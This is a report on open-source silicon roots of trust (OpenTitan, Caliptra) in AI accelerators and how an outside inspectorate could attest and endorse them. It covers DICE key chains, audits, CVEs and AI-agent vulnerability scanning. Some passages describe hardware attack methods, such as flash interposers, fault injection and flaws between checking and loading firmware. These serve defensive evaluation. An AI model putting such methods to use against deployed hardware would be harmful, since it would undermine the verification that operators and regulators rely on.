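# Open-source silicon roots of trust and the endorsement of AI accelerators by parties other than the chip vendor

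## What a root of trust proves and who vouches for it

A root of trust is the small part of a chip that starts first at power-on, holds the chip's secret keys and attests to whatever runs after it. Like most modern processors, AI accelerators have one. These are the specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), on which companies train and run AI models. An accelerator can use its root of trust to show someone over a network which chip it is, which firmware it has started and whether its debugging ports are open. Cloud customers already rely on this when they send confidential data or a secret model to a machine they will never see.

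The company that sells the accelerator normally designs the root of trust, keeps the design secret and signs the certificate that others rely on to trust the chip's key. This matters little to a customer who already trusts the vendor, but a regulator checking a licence condition or a government importing chips from a rival may want more assurance. Two projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, each publish the source of a root of trust. An outside endorser, meaning a party other than the vendor, might therefore be able to inspect the design, check that the delivered chips contain it, and vouch for them in its own name.

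In a hypothetical case, an operator installs 10,000 accelerators in its own data centre, and an inspectorate acts as the outside endorser. The inspectorate has to be able to confirm that a report attributed to one of those chips really came from it. It does not fully trust the operator, who can open the racks at night and may gain from passing off something else in the chips' place. It would also rather not take the vendor's word for everything. Nobody is going to take apart 10,000 working accelerators to inspect them, so the inspectorate will have to rely on signatures for what it believes about most of them.

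### One attestation, from the chip to the verifier

A device that signs messages holds two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone who has the public key can check that signature, and nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular private key signed a particular message, but not who or what that holder is. That information comes from a certificate, which is a message, signed by another party, stating that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Organisations that sign certificates as a service are called certificate authorities. A further certificate may give grounds for trusting the signer of the first, but the chain has to end at a key that the person checking has simply decided to accept.

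*TCG Attestation Framework Part 1*, from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that produced several of the standards in this field, defines attestation as a process for determining that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorised changes. The usual names for the roles in attestation come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document.

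Suppose the inspectorate's server checks one accelerator among the 10,000. It sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Since power-on, the root of trust has been collecting a hash of each piece of firmware, a short fingerprint that comes out completely different if a single bit of the firmware changes. The chip puts these hashes, its debug settings and the nonce into a report, signs the report and sends it back with its certificates. Birkholz and colleagues call the signed report *evidence*. The nonce stops the operator from replaying a clean report recorded last month, but it shows only that the signature is recent. The chip may have computed the hashes much earlier, and its state can change a moment after it sends the report.

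At this stage the server has confirmed only that somebody's private key signed a well-formed report. A laptop running a short script could produce such a report with a key pair it had just generated. To rule this out, the server needs an *endorsement*, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given kind and that the private key exists only inside that chip's hardware. The *verifier*, here the inspectorate's server, checks the report against the endorsement, compares the hashes with a list of expected ones (reference values) and applies its owner's policy. Somebody must then act on the result because, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out, a verifier that merely logs reports where nobody checks them has no effect on security.

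The endorsement carries more weight than the rest because each layer of firmware measures the next, which leaves nothing to measure the first. Birkholz and colleagues use the term "roots of trust" for components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence exists about them. A root of trust can prove quite a lot about what runs after it, but it can't prove that it is trustworthy itself. The endorser makes that claim, which is a factual one about a piece of silicon and the factory that made it.

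An endorser can vouch for chips in two ways. It can run a certificate authority and sign a certificate for each chip, or it can give the verifier a list of accepted public keys. A list for 10,000 chips would take just under a megabyte, at 97 bytes for a common type of elliptic-curve key. The hard part is knowing that each key is in a real chip. Birkholz and colleagues say this can be established by asking an existing endorser or by analyzing the security of the specific device. They also explain that owners often want to run their own endorser because physical possession of a device makes many attacks possible, so a company may reasonably trust only the machines on its own premises. This reasoning is a problem for the inspectorate, because the premises belong to the party it distrusts.

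### From one secret to a chain of keys

If a chip used one stored signing key for everything, any firmware that obtained the key could sign false reports for ever. Most current designs avoid this with the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme that the Trusted Computing Group standardised. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* sets out a compact version.

It starts from the unique device secret, a random number particular to the chip. Only the hardware and the ROM, the boot code fixed at manufacture, ever get to use it. On each start the ROM hashes the first piece of changeable firmware together with the chip's security settings. It feeds the device secret and that hash into a one-way function, and out comes a new secret, the compound device identifier or CDI. From the device secret the ROM also derives a key pair, and from the CDI another, and it uses the private key of the first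 pair to sign a certificate for the second. Before it lets the firmware run, it locks the device secret away and destroys the private key it derived from it. The firmware receives only the CDI and the certificate, and repeats the same procedure on the next piece of firmware. Simplified a little, the arithmetic is

```
CDI(1) = KDF( device secret, H(first firmware, settings) )
CDI(2) = KDF( CDI(1),        H(next firmware,  settings) )
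```

where H is the hash and KDF, a key derivation function, is the one-way step. The same chip running the same firmware under the same settings arrives at the same secrets every time. If one bit of the firmware changes, the secret that comes out is unrelated to the old one. And firmware that holds CDI(1) cannot work backwards to the device secret.

Caliptra uses a longer chain, with extra links for the chip's permanent identity and its owner. The CHIPS Alliance (2025) specification lists the following keys, from most permanent to most changeable.

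| Key | What the chip derives it from | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID, the permanent identity | the unique device secret | the vendor's provisioning certificate authority |
| LDevID, the second identity | the device secret and any random bits the owner has added | the chip, with IDevID |
| AliasFMC | the secret behind LDevID, the hash of the first changeable firmware and the security state | the chip, with LDevID |
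| AliasRT | the secret behind AliasFMC and the hash of the main (runtime) firmware | the chip, with AliasFMC |
| Keys for the rest of the accelerator | secrets that the runtime firmware manages | the chip, with AliasRT |

The chip itself issues every certificate below the first row. Only the IDevID certificate has to come from outside, and because a chip cannot renew its IDevID, that certificate is valid until 31 December 9999. In version 2.0, each certificate carries two signatures, one from an elliptic-curve scheme and one from ML-DSA-87, a scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A verifier that requires both signatures is safe as long as at least one of the schemes remains secure.

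The lower rows help a verifier detect changes to the firmware. If the operator manages to load an altered runtime firmware, the layer before it hashes the altered code, derives a new AliasRT key, and signs a certificate containing the new hash. The altered firmware can sign any report with its new key, but not with the old one, because it never receives the secret from which the old key was derived. Before reading any report, the verifier reads the certificate, which the earlier layer signed. Similarly, if someone has unlocked debugging, the AliasFMC certificate carries a flag for it.

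LDevID addresses theft of the device secret. A thief who copied that secret in the factory could compute IDevID and fully imitate the chip. After delivery, an owner can burn up to 32 bytes of fresh random bits into the chip's fuses, and from the next reset the chip has an LDevID that the thief cannot derive. CHIPS Alliance points out that the chip signs its new LDevID with IDevID, and the thief can forge that signature, so the owner needs another reason to trust the new key, such as having the chip physically in hand at the time. The inspectorate faces a further difficulty because the owner would ordinarily be the operator.

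The scheme also does not protect a secret from someone who can physically extract it from the silicon. CHIPS Alliance includes power analysis and fault injection (disturbing the chip with voltage spikes or electromagnetic pulses) in Caliptra's threat model, but excludes attacks that open the package. An operator with 10,000 chips and a private laboratory might open one. Because each chip has its own secret, a successful attack exposes only that chip's identity, but one imitation chip may be enough to cheat.

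OpenTitan follows the same pattern under other names. Its Creator Identity corresponds to IDevID, and *Device Attestation* makes the Silicon Creator, the project's term for the chip vendor, responsible for certifying it. The Creator Identity certifies an Owner Identity, which the chip regenerates whenever ownership changes, and the Owner Identity certifies the keys that applications use. OpenTitan differs from Caliptra in how it derives the permanent identity. *Identities and Root Keys* includes a hash of the ROM, the chip's life-cycle state and a secret constant built into the gates, as well as the random root key. Two chips with identical fuses but different boot code would therefore have different identities, and a certificate for one would not match the other. This ties the key more closely to the published design than Caliptra does, where IDevID depends on the device secret alone. The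 original signer of the certificate must still know that the chip contained the right ROM when it signed.

### Three powers over a chip

Control over an accelerator's root of trust involves at least three powers, which different parties can hold. The first is vouching for identity, which means deciding which keys count as belonging to genuine chips. The second is authorising firmware. The chip checks a signature before it runs new code, so this power belongs to whoever holds the signing key. The third is appraising reports, which means deciding which hashes and settings are acceptable.

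An inspectorate that could only vouch for identity could tell the 10,000 accelerators from other hardware. But the vendor could still sign new firmware that changed what the chips do, and the inspectorate would see only an unfamiliar hash. If it held only the firmware key, it could keep genuine chips on approved code, but it could not tell remotely whether it was communicating with one of them. If it controlled only appraisal, it could set as strict a policy as it liked, but it would depend on others for the inputs to that policy.

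Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft out for public review since July, counts both reference values and identity certificates as endorsements, whereas Birkholz and colleagues separate reference values from endorsements. Their separation is more useful here because a party may know which key belongs to a chip without knowing which firmware is trustworthy.

On a typical closed accelerator today, the vendor holds nearly all of this. NVIDIA's GPUs are an example that the company documents fairly well. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into it at manufacture and that no software, firmware or host system can read. NVIDIA also runs the certificate infrastructure for its own devices, called NVIDIA Device Identity Services. Through a service described in its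 *API Documentation*, it answers queries about whether a device's identity certificate is still valid, so NVIDIA can both grant and withdraw a device's identity.

NVIDIA says in documentation last updated in March 2026 that, for separate root-of-trust chips, which it calls external roots of trust, attestation certificates from anyone other than NVIDIA "are not supported". Its BlueField-3 network processor comes with NVIDIA's certificate chain in one slot, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists further slots in which customers can install their own chains. Evidently, the hardware does not prevent a second endorser, and the vendor chooses product by product whether to allow one.

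*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that secure boot on these GPUs runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The protections it describes don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, much as Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the chip package.

Outsiders have made the most progress in appraisal, but they still rely on NVIDIA's reference values. A customer can send a GPU's report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or check it with a local verifier. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, both methods compare the report with "golden" measurements that NVIDIA publishes and signs. Intel's competing service, Intel Trust Authority, can make the comparison with its own verifier instead of forwarding the report to NVIDIA's attestation service, so it depends less on that service being available. It still fetches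 the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A customer could compile its own list of hashes from chips it already trusts, but without the firmware's source code, a matching hash would show only that the firmware matches what those chips ran, not what it does.

If the 10,000 accelerators in the example were closed GPUs of this sort, the inspectorate could run its own verifier, write its own policy, and sign its own certificate for every chip's public key. But it would only be countersigning the vendor's claim, because it would have no independent reason to believe that claim.

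### The two open designs

OpenTitan and Caliptra matter to the inspectorate because they might supply such a reason. Google and several partner companies announced OpenTitan in 2019, and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, runs it with its member companies. The project publishes the RTL (the source code of the circuit, from which engineers produce the physical layout), the ROM and firmware source, the tests and the documentation. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the design without publishing the changes. The project also assigns each Silicon Creator a 16-bit number that goes into every chip's device identifier.

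In OpenTitan, the Silicon Creator makes, packages and tests the chip and gives it its first identity. The Silicon Creator can be one entity or a "logical collection of entities". It signs the first stage of changeable firmware, and a Silicon Owner signs the bootloader and kernel that follow. The owner can also certify the Owner Identity with its own certificate authority as soon as it takes possession. OpenTitan's design therefore already divides both the power to authorise firmware and the power to vouch for identity between creator and owner, at least on paper, and an outside endorser would not have to introduce that division.

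Caliptra is younger and narrower in scope. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began it at the Open Compute Project, an industry body through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware. The Open Compute Project still publishes the major versions of the specification (1.0 in March 2024 and 2.0 in July 2025), while CHIPS Alliance, a project under the Linux Foundation, now hosts the source code. Caliptra is a block built into a larger chip, such as a processor or GPU, and occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre in a modern manufacturing process. CHIPS Alliance's project home page, *Caliptra*, lists ten public repositories covering the circuit, the ROM, the firmware and supporting tools, with all the code under Apache 2.0. Both the vendor and the owner must sign Caliptra's own firmware. The vendor certifies IDevID, but an owner's certificate authority may add its own certificate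 for IDevID, LDevID or AliasFMC.

A slide deck, also titled CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, sets out the project's governance rules. Anyone may attend the meetings or build the block into a chip, and anyone who signs a licence agreement may contribute. A committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any two of them can block a change. All four design their own AI accelerators, and no regulator, buyers' group or foreign government has a seat. The same committee licenses the Caliptra trademark. An inspectorate that wanted, say, an extra slot for its own key could propose it to the committee. If the committee declined, the inspectorate could add the slot to its own copy of the code, but it could not use that version unless an accelerator vendor agreed to put it in a chip.

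## Inspecting the published design

Before the inspectorate vouches for 10,000 accelerators, it needs to assess the root of trust inside them. If the vendor used Caliptra or OpenTitan, the inspectorate can download the source and inspect it without the vendor's permission. The value of that inspection depends on what the inspectorate can establish from the files and how much weight it can give to finding no flaws.

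### What an outsider can do with the source

Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells tools for finding flaws in chip designs, counts more than 700 files and 300,000 lines of RTL in Caliptra alone. An inspector can run the design as well as read it. A simulator turns the RTL into an ordinary program that behaves as the circuit would on each clock cycle, so the inspector can feed it a malformed firmware image and see what happens without needing a chip.

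Formal verification checks one narrow property of a design against every possible input, whereas a simulation covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. The inspector writes down the property, for instance that no instruction can read a certain key slot after the ROM has locked it, and a program searches for any sequence of inputs that would violate it. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds in every state the circuit can reach. The proof doesn't cover other properties, and it depends on the inspector's assumptions about the rest of the chip.

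Independent firms formally verify Caliptra, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a post by Microsoft's Bryankel (2025) that does not name the firms. The project also publishes its test benches, test cases and coverage reports, which record how much of the circuit the tests exercised. An inspector can rerun the tests, look for what they missed and add new ones.

If an inspector compiles the published source and gets the same hash that an accelerator reports for its firmware, the inspector knows which source that firmware came from. This requires a reproducible build, in which two people who compile the same source get bit-for-bit identical files. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, because compilers differ between versions or insert dates and folder names into their output, so everyone has to use exactly the same tools.

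Caliptra's ROM is harder to check this way because the permanent identity, unlike OpenTitan's, does not depend on the ROM. An inspector can rebuild the ROM to learn what should be in the chip, but needs other evidence to confirm that the chip contains it.

A vendor with a closed design can let a reviewer do much of the same work under a confidentiality agreement.

| Work | What it can establish | With a closed design, under a confidentiality agreement |
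|---|---|---|
| Read the source | Whether the design matches its documentation and resists known kinds of attack | Possible, for reviewers the vendor accepts |
| Simulate it | How it behaves on chosen inputs | Possible, if the vendor supplies the RTL and models |
| Prove properties | That a stated property holds in every reachable state | Possible, but outsiders cannot check the proof |
| Rebuild and compare hashes | Which source a given hash came from | Possible for the reviewer, whose word others must take |
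| Rerun the tests | Whether the project's results are repeatable | Possible only if the vendor hands the tests over |

### Reviews under the S.A.F.E. scheme

The Open Compute Project launched a scheme for such reviews, usually known as S.A.F.E., in 2023. OCP Security Workgroup's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out the procedure. A device vendor chooses a company from a list of approved reviewers, agrees the scope with it and gives it the source. Scope 1 covers code and architecture, scope 2 covers the boundaries between components with different levels of trust, and scope 3 covers physical attacks. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), a brochure from a company that offers these reviews, recommends that a scope 3 review "ideally" include reading the RTL, so even a review at that level may omit the RTL.

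The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed report, usually under a confidentiality agreement. It also signs a short report for publication, which identifies the firmware by its hash and lists each vulnerability with a severity score. A reviewer must not be controlled by a company it audits or have ties to a firm that sells exploits.

Microsoft describes what the reviewer signs as an attestation "to the quality of the component". That seems generous. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), written by people who carry out such reviews at the security company NCC Group, explains that nobody passes or fails a S.A.F.E. review and that the reviewer publishes nothing unless the vendor asks. The vendor can also hold back individual findings, or the whole report, typically for up to 90 days. The reviewer's main recourse is to refuse to issue the short report if the vendor has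 withheld too much. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added a companion document with security requirements for particular kinds of device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* presents it as the guidance that S.A.F.E. lacked.

A short report on closed firmware is useful to the inspectorate because it means a competent outsider has seen the code behind a particular hash. But the inspectorate cannot read the detailed report or send in a second reviewer to check the first, so it relies on a company the vendor selected instead of on the vendor. The framework lets customers request a review, so a large buyer, or a regulator that grants licences, could at least press for one.

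### What auditors have found in the open designs

NCC Group reviewed Caliptra v0.9 for Microsoft under S.A.F.E. in August and September 2023. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM and the two layers of firmware above it. They reported 26 findings, none critical: two high, five medium, six low and thirteen informational.

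Both high-severity findings would have concerned the inspectorate. The first was a flaw in the ROM's check on new firmware. Another part of the chip could interfere with a shared hashing circuit, so that the ROM approved a clean image while the chip loaded a malicious one. The second was a flaw in the code that manages keys for the rest of the chip, and it could cause a chip to sign a report with a different key from the one in its certificate chain.

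NCC Group's full report classifies half of the 26 findings as informational. The Caliptra team accepted the risk of one of those instead of changing the code, and NCC Group retested the rest in October 2023 and confirmed the fixes. But NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), a summary page, describes all 26 as vulnerabilities that the team promptly addressed.

The review also had gaps. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, but it contained hundreds of blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer must prevent some of those errors. The consultants did not have time to read all of these blocks. The RTL was outside their scope, although they looked briefly at the elliptic-curve circuits and found no flaws in the checks they examined. For one component they had to work from an outdated standard, because the Trusted Computing Group shared the current draft only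 with its members.

NCC Group published the whole 71-page report, with excerpts of the code and links to the changes that fixed it. Readers can therefore judge whether each finding was adequately fixed, which the short report on a closed product does not allow. Eric Eilertson of Microsoft, one of the report's two recipients, guided version 1.0 of the S.A.F.E. framework, and Jeremy Boone, one of the report's four authors, had worked on an earlier draft of the framework. Such overlap is to be expected in a small field and is no reason to doubt the findings. A government that distrusts American companies would probably still want its own reviewer, and with an open design it can appoint one.

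Caliptra has changed a great deal since v0.9. A single line in CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides lists S.A.F.E. audits of the RTL, as well as the ROM and firmware, among the project's benefits.

In May 2026 Caspia Technologies announced that its automated analyser had found 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority items in Caliptra's RTL. The one class it described involves circuits that move through a series of states and store the current state as a pattern of bits. If the pattern for a protected state is too similar to the pattern for an ordinary one, a well-timed electrical disturbance can push the circuit from one state to the other. Kisliakov and colleagues had recommended safer encodings in 2023, and the project had opened an issue to consider them for Caliptra's security state.

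Caspia's figures come from a press release for the product that generated them. The release doesn't list the findings or include the number that Caliptra's maintainers accept. Caspia's count of ten critical findings therefore can't be compared with NCC Group's count of zero, which was the judgement of two people who had read the firmware. But because the RTL is public, anyone with a similar tool can check Caspia's figures.

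Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, has done the most thorough physical testing of OpenTitan. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests on engineering and production chips made by Nuvoton. The team etched and milled the chips to expose the silicon, measured side channels (power use and similar signals that can leak a key), and tried to cause errors with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. These tests represent a stronger attacker than Caliptra's threat model covers.

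Fraunhofer AISEC reports that the work led to several hardening measures, but does not say how many problems were found or how severe they were. The laboratory site is certified at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for security evaluation, but the certificate covers the site's procedures, not the chip. An inspectorate may get more use from the project's test catalogue, since another laboratory can repeat the published side-channel and fault-injection tests on chips it has bought itself. In June 2026 the institute joined OpenTitan as a testing partner. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says the institute will test designs before and after tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the fab.

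### Searching with AI agents

A person needs weeks to read the code of a root of trust, and the code changes in the meantime. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues described in *MJOLNIR* (November 2026) how AI agents can do part of this reading. They ran their system on Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, a third open project whose firmware runs on the chips that check a server's other components.

General-purpose bug-finding agents do badly on root-of-trust code. They usually look for crashes, but a root of trust can fail without crashing, for example by executing a command from an unauthorised caller. Some of the code's defences also look like mistakes. OpenTitan's firmware checks the same value twice in a row and stores "true" and "false" as long, dissimilar numbers, so that one electrical glitch cannot turn a refusal into an approval. An agent that doesn't know this reports the second check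 as redundant and overlooks places where such a check is missing.

Mjolnir therefore starts with an agent that surveys the project and summarises its boundaries, conventions and deliberate oddities. Every later agent that searches or reviews the code gets this summary and a threat model of at most 90 lines. One agent then audits each source file and lists possible flaws, and another merges duplicates. A sceptical reviewer rejects any that the source code does not support. For each remaining flaw, a further agent writes a test that tries to trigger it in the project's own simulator or test system. An automatic check marks the test as unverified if the agent altered the product's code to make it work, and the reviewer then examines the result again.

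MacDonald and colleagues scanned 344 files with about 72,000 lines of code. The table gives the results for one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The projects' maintainers decided which findings were real.

| Target | Findings after review | Reproduced by a test | Confirmed | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware (three runs) | 24 | about 21 | 24 | 0 |
| Caliptra companion controller, ROM and protocols | 10 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
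| Caliptra key-derivation component | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| OpenTitan first changeable firmware | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenTitan top-level RTL | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenPRoT services | 11 | 8 | 10 | 1 |

The researchers also tried Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Caliptra's runtime firmware. Maintainers confirmed 10 of a sample of 12 findings from Gemini 4 Argon and all three from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Altogether, 64 of 68 labelled findings were real, a false-positive rate of about 6%. When a single agent searched the runtime firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash and without any of this setup, 21% to 33% of its labelled findings were false.

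The 64 include duplicates, because 37 of them come from repeated runs on Caliptra's runtime firmware and the study counts a flaw each time a run finds it. Whether a flaw is real is also a matter of judgement. Maintainers who labelled the same Caliptra runtime finding agreed only 51% of the time, mainly because one of them gave less weight to a missing safeguard that an attacker could not exploit by itself. MacDonald and colleagues settled the disputes by rechecking the source code. If they drop every disputed finding, the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash is still 18 out of 18. Four of the five authors did the work while at Google, which helped found both Caliptra and OpenTitan, so the study was close to an internal audit.

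An endorser should care at least as much about what Mjolnir misses. MacDonald and colleagues went through the changes to Caliptra's core firmware after a March 2026 release and identified 34 security-relevant bugs that developers had fixed by late October. They then ran Mjolnir on the March release, and it found 10 of the 34 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, the agents that read the files had noticed 18, but the sceptical reviewer rejected eight of them. Finding many of the bugs that both models missed required knowledge of an outside standard or of what the hardware keeps across a reset.

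The search costs only $8 to $180 per run on the runtime firmware, and the tool is public, so an inspectorate with a few engineers could scan every release. But a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the firmware has no bugs, because the better of these two models misses half the known ones. The clean result for Caliptra's key-derivation component calls for the same caution, since NCC Group reported 11 findings there in 2023.

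Only five of the 34 bugs led to a public advisory. Developers fixed the other 29 during routine work, and some of those fixes were to unfinished features or were extra hardening. An endorser that followed only the advisories would have missed all 29, so it has to follow the code too.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Mjolnir would also help attackers. MacDonald and colleagues accept this but argue that it helps defenders more, because attackers can already get exploits from general-purpose models. Three root-of-trust projects now run Mjolnir on proposed changes, and it scanned more than 800 changes in four months. Scanning at this stage can catch a flaw before anyone manufactures a chip that contains it.

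Their results also partly support the opposite view. In five runs of the same model on the same code, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one run. A defender who scans three times will miss flaws that an attacker may find with a fourth scan, and the attacker pays the same price per scan and needs only one flaw. Public fixes add another risk because an attacker can work out the flaw from the change while chips in the field still run the old code. MacDonald and colleagues withhold the details of their new findings until the projects have fixed them.

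However, secrecy protects a design less than one might expect. Outsiders found flaws that no update could fix in the boot ROMs of Apple devices and the Nintendo Switch, even though neither company had published the source code. A closed design is also more likely to stop the inspectorate than a well-funded attacker, who can buy chips, take them apart and perhaps bribe an engineer.

On balance, the case for openness looks strong before manufacture, when a flaw can be fixed by changing the source code. It is weaker afterwards, especially for the ROM, which can't be patched, because the operator the inspectorate distrusts holds the chips and can read the same advisories. An endorser could reasonably refuse to vouch for a ROM unless its source was public for some months before tape-out and outsiders spent that time trying to break it.

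### When a flaw turns up after manufacture

Most of Caliptra's advisories from 2026 concern firmware, which a vendor can replace. The most severe, scored 7.2 out of 10, is OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The runtime firmware misinterpreted the result of one of its own checks, so it could accept unverified firmware for the companion controller during an update. In OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026), the firmware omitted a step in an encryption routine. In OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026), which an early prototype of Mjolnir found, it failed to check whether a caller had permission.

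New firmware solves the problem only if the chip stops accepting the old version. The CHIPS Alliance specification reserves some fuses for a minimum security version, so that a chip can reject firmware below it, and others for revoking the vendor's old signing keys. Another fuse turns the version check off, and an endorser would want to know how the vendor has set it. The inspectorate's own verifier can also reject any chip that reports the hash of a flawed version. But each repaired version has a new hash, so somebody must review and rebuild it before the verifier accepts it. CHIPS Alliance versions the RTL, the ROM and the two layers of firmware separately, so there are four version numbers to track.

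Nobody can replace the ROM or the circuits in a finished chip. *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 of Caliptra's ROM. An attacker who already controls the companion controller's firmware can alter Caliptra's own firmware after the ROM has checked it and before the chip loads it. The chip still reports the hash of the version the ROM checked. The inspectorate's server would therefore receive a valid signature, a valid certificate and the expected hash from a chip running altered firmware.

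This is the same kind of flaw that NCC Group found in the ROM in 2023, a gap between checking an image and loading it. This one appeared in a version of the design with many new parts. The Caliptra team, which issues its own advisories, rated it medium, at 5.6, because an attacker must already have a lot of control to exploit it. That seems fair for most customers, but an inspectorate that exists to catch an operator lying about its firmware might rate it higher. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes another flaw that lies partly in the ROM, where the check on a debugging permit did not tie the permit to one chip. It scores only 1.8, since an attacker would need access to the service that signs the permits.

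An endorser can respond to a ROM flaw by requiring sound firmware in the surrounding components, by accepting reports from the affected chips for fewer purposes, or by withdrawing its endorsement. To do so, it must record which ROM version each endorsed chip contains. It also needs to hear of flaws early, but OpenTitan's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* asks people to report flaws privately and not to publish them until a fix or mitigation is in place. Since September 2026, lowRISC has also had to warn European authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw. An inspectorate outside Europe gets no such warning under the policy and would have to negotiate for one.

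### What an auditor could sign

Suppose the vendor of the 10,000 accelerators says that they contain Caliptra with ROM version 2.1.1, and the inspectorate's auditor has done all the work described above. The auditor could then truthfully sign a statement like this one:

We examined the source of Caliptra's RTL, ROM and firmware at the releases listed in Annex A. We compiled the ROM and firmware ourselves, obtaining the hashes in Annex B, and reran the project's published tests (results in Annex C). We also proved the RTL properties in Annex D, under the assumptions about the surrounding chip stated there. ROM 2.1.1 contains the flaw CVE-2026-11835. An attacker who controls the companion controller's firmware can make the chip report firmware that it is not running, and no update can replace the ROM. Annex E lists the other flaws we know of. In 60 person-days of reading and five automated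 scans we found no further way to bypass secure boot, extract the device secret or forge a report, but there may be one. We examined only source code, so we do not know whether any chip contains this design, or how its vendor has connected it to the rest of the accelerator.

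## Checking how the open block is built into an accelerator

An auditor who has read all of Caliptra's source still has to find out whether the 10,000 accelerators contain Caliptra and what the vendor has connected to it. The vendor knows both, but everyone else has to rely on public statements, the chips' certificates and whatever the vendor agrees to show them.

### Which accelerators contain an open root of trust

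CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra 2.0 specification calls the block "a committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning that the companies have committed to including it in a planned generation of products. It doesn't name the product models or say whether they are processors, accelerators or both. The design is meant for data-centre GPUs as well as processors, which are the top priority, but that doesn't commit any company to putting it in a GPU. The specification lists no commitment from NVIDIA, although NVIDIA helped to found the project.

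Other statements claim more but are less precise. Soon after the project's launch in 2022, SemiAnalysis's *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips* forecast that every data-centre chip from Microsoft, Google, AMD and NVIDIA would contain the block, and reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming for 2024. In October 2025 Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" without naming a chip. Axiado describes Caliptra as a component of its TCU, but the TCU is a server security chip, not an accelerator.

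The inspectorate can't tell from any of this, or from a company's seat on the project's committee, whether a particular accelerator contains Caliptra. It needs a written statement from the vendor that covers the exact model and revision of the chip and gives the RTL and ROM releases. It can't work out these releases from the firmware, because version 1.2 of the runtime firmware runs on both the 1.0 and 1.1 circuits, according to the copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms.

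The chip's certificates are weak evidence too. Caliptra's ROM writes the name "Caliptra 1.0 LDevID" into the certificate for the second identity, but any other circuit could write the same words. Because the specification is public, a supplier could write its own RTL to match it, keep that RTL secret, and sell a block that accepts the same commands and issues the same kinds of certificate. A vendor could also change the open RTL and keep the changes secret, as the licence allows. In either case, a verifier would notice nothing unusual, and the inspectorate would be relying on a root of trust whose interface is public but whose actual RTL is not.

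### Separate chips and built-in blocks

OpenTitan began as a discrete chip called Earl Grey. A server maker can solder such a chip to the board next to the processors and accelerators. SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell all used some kind of separate chip as the root of trust for a whole server.

A discrete root-of-trust chip has its own device secret, so a certificate for its key authenticates only that chip. Suppose each of the operator's boards carries an OpenTitan chip that reads the accelerator's firmware from flash memory, checks the signature and records the hash before it lets the accelerator start. If the operator solders an interposer, a small device that can substitute data, onto the wires to the flash memory, it can give OpenTitan the approved firmware and the accelerator something else. OpenTitan then signs an accurate report of what it read, which is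 not what the accelerator is running. CHIPS Alliance says that physical attackers with "reasonable skill" can get past a discrete root of trust in this way.

The operator could also replace the accelerator with a different one. OpenTitan could detect this if the accelerator had its own identity key, but then somebody would have to vouch for that key, which is the problem the inspectorate started with.

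A root of trust inside the accelerator's die makes both attacks much harder. The operator can't remove it without destroying the accelerator, and it can check firmware after the firmware has crossed the exposed wires on the board.

OpenTitan also has integrated versions. The datasheet for one of them, Darjeeling, shows that it derives from the discrete chip. The design still contained some parts that only a separate chip needs, and the circuit that would control debug access across the larger chip was still under development.

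OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* explains how an integrated version would boot. Most of the existing ROM stays as an unpatchable base, which the document says will be "free of bugs", though nobody can guarantee that. The integrator adds a second ROM partition with boot code for its own chip. This partition accepts signed patches, which the integrator stores in one-time programmable memory. An endorser would therefore have to read the integrator's boot code as well as the project's, and record which patches each chip has.

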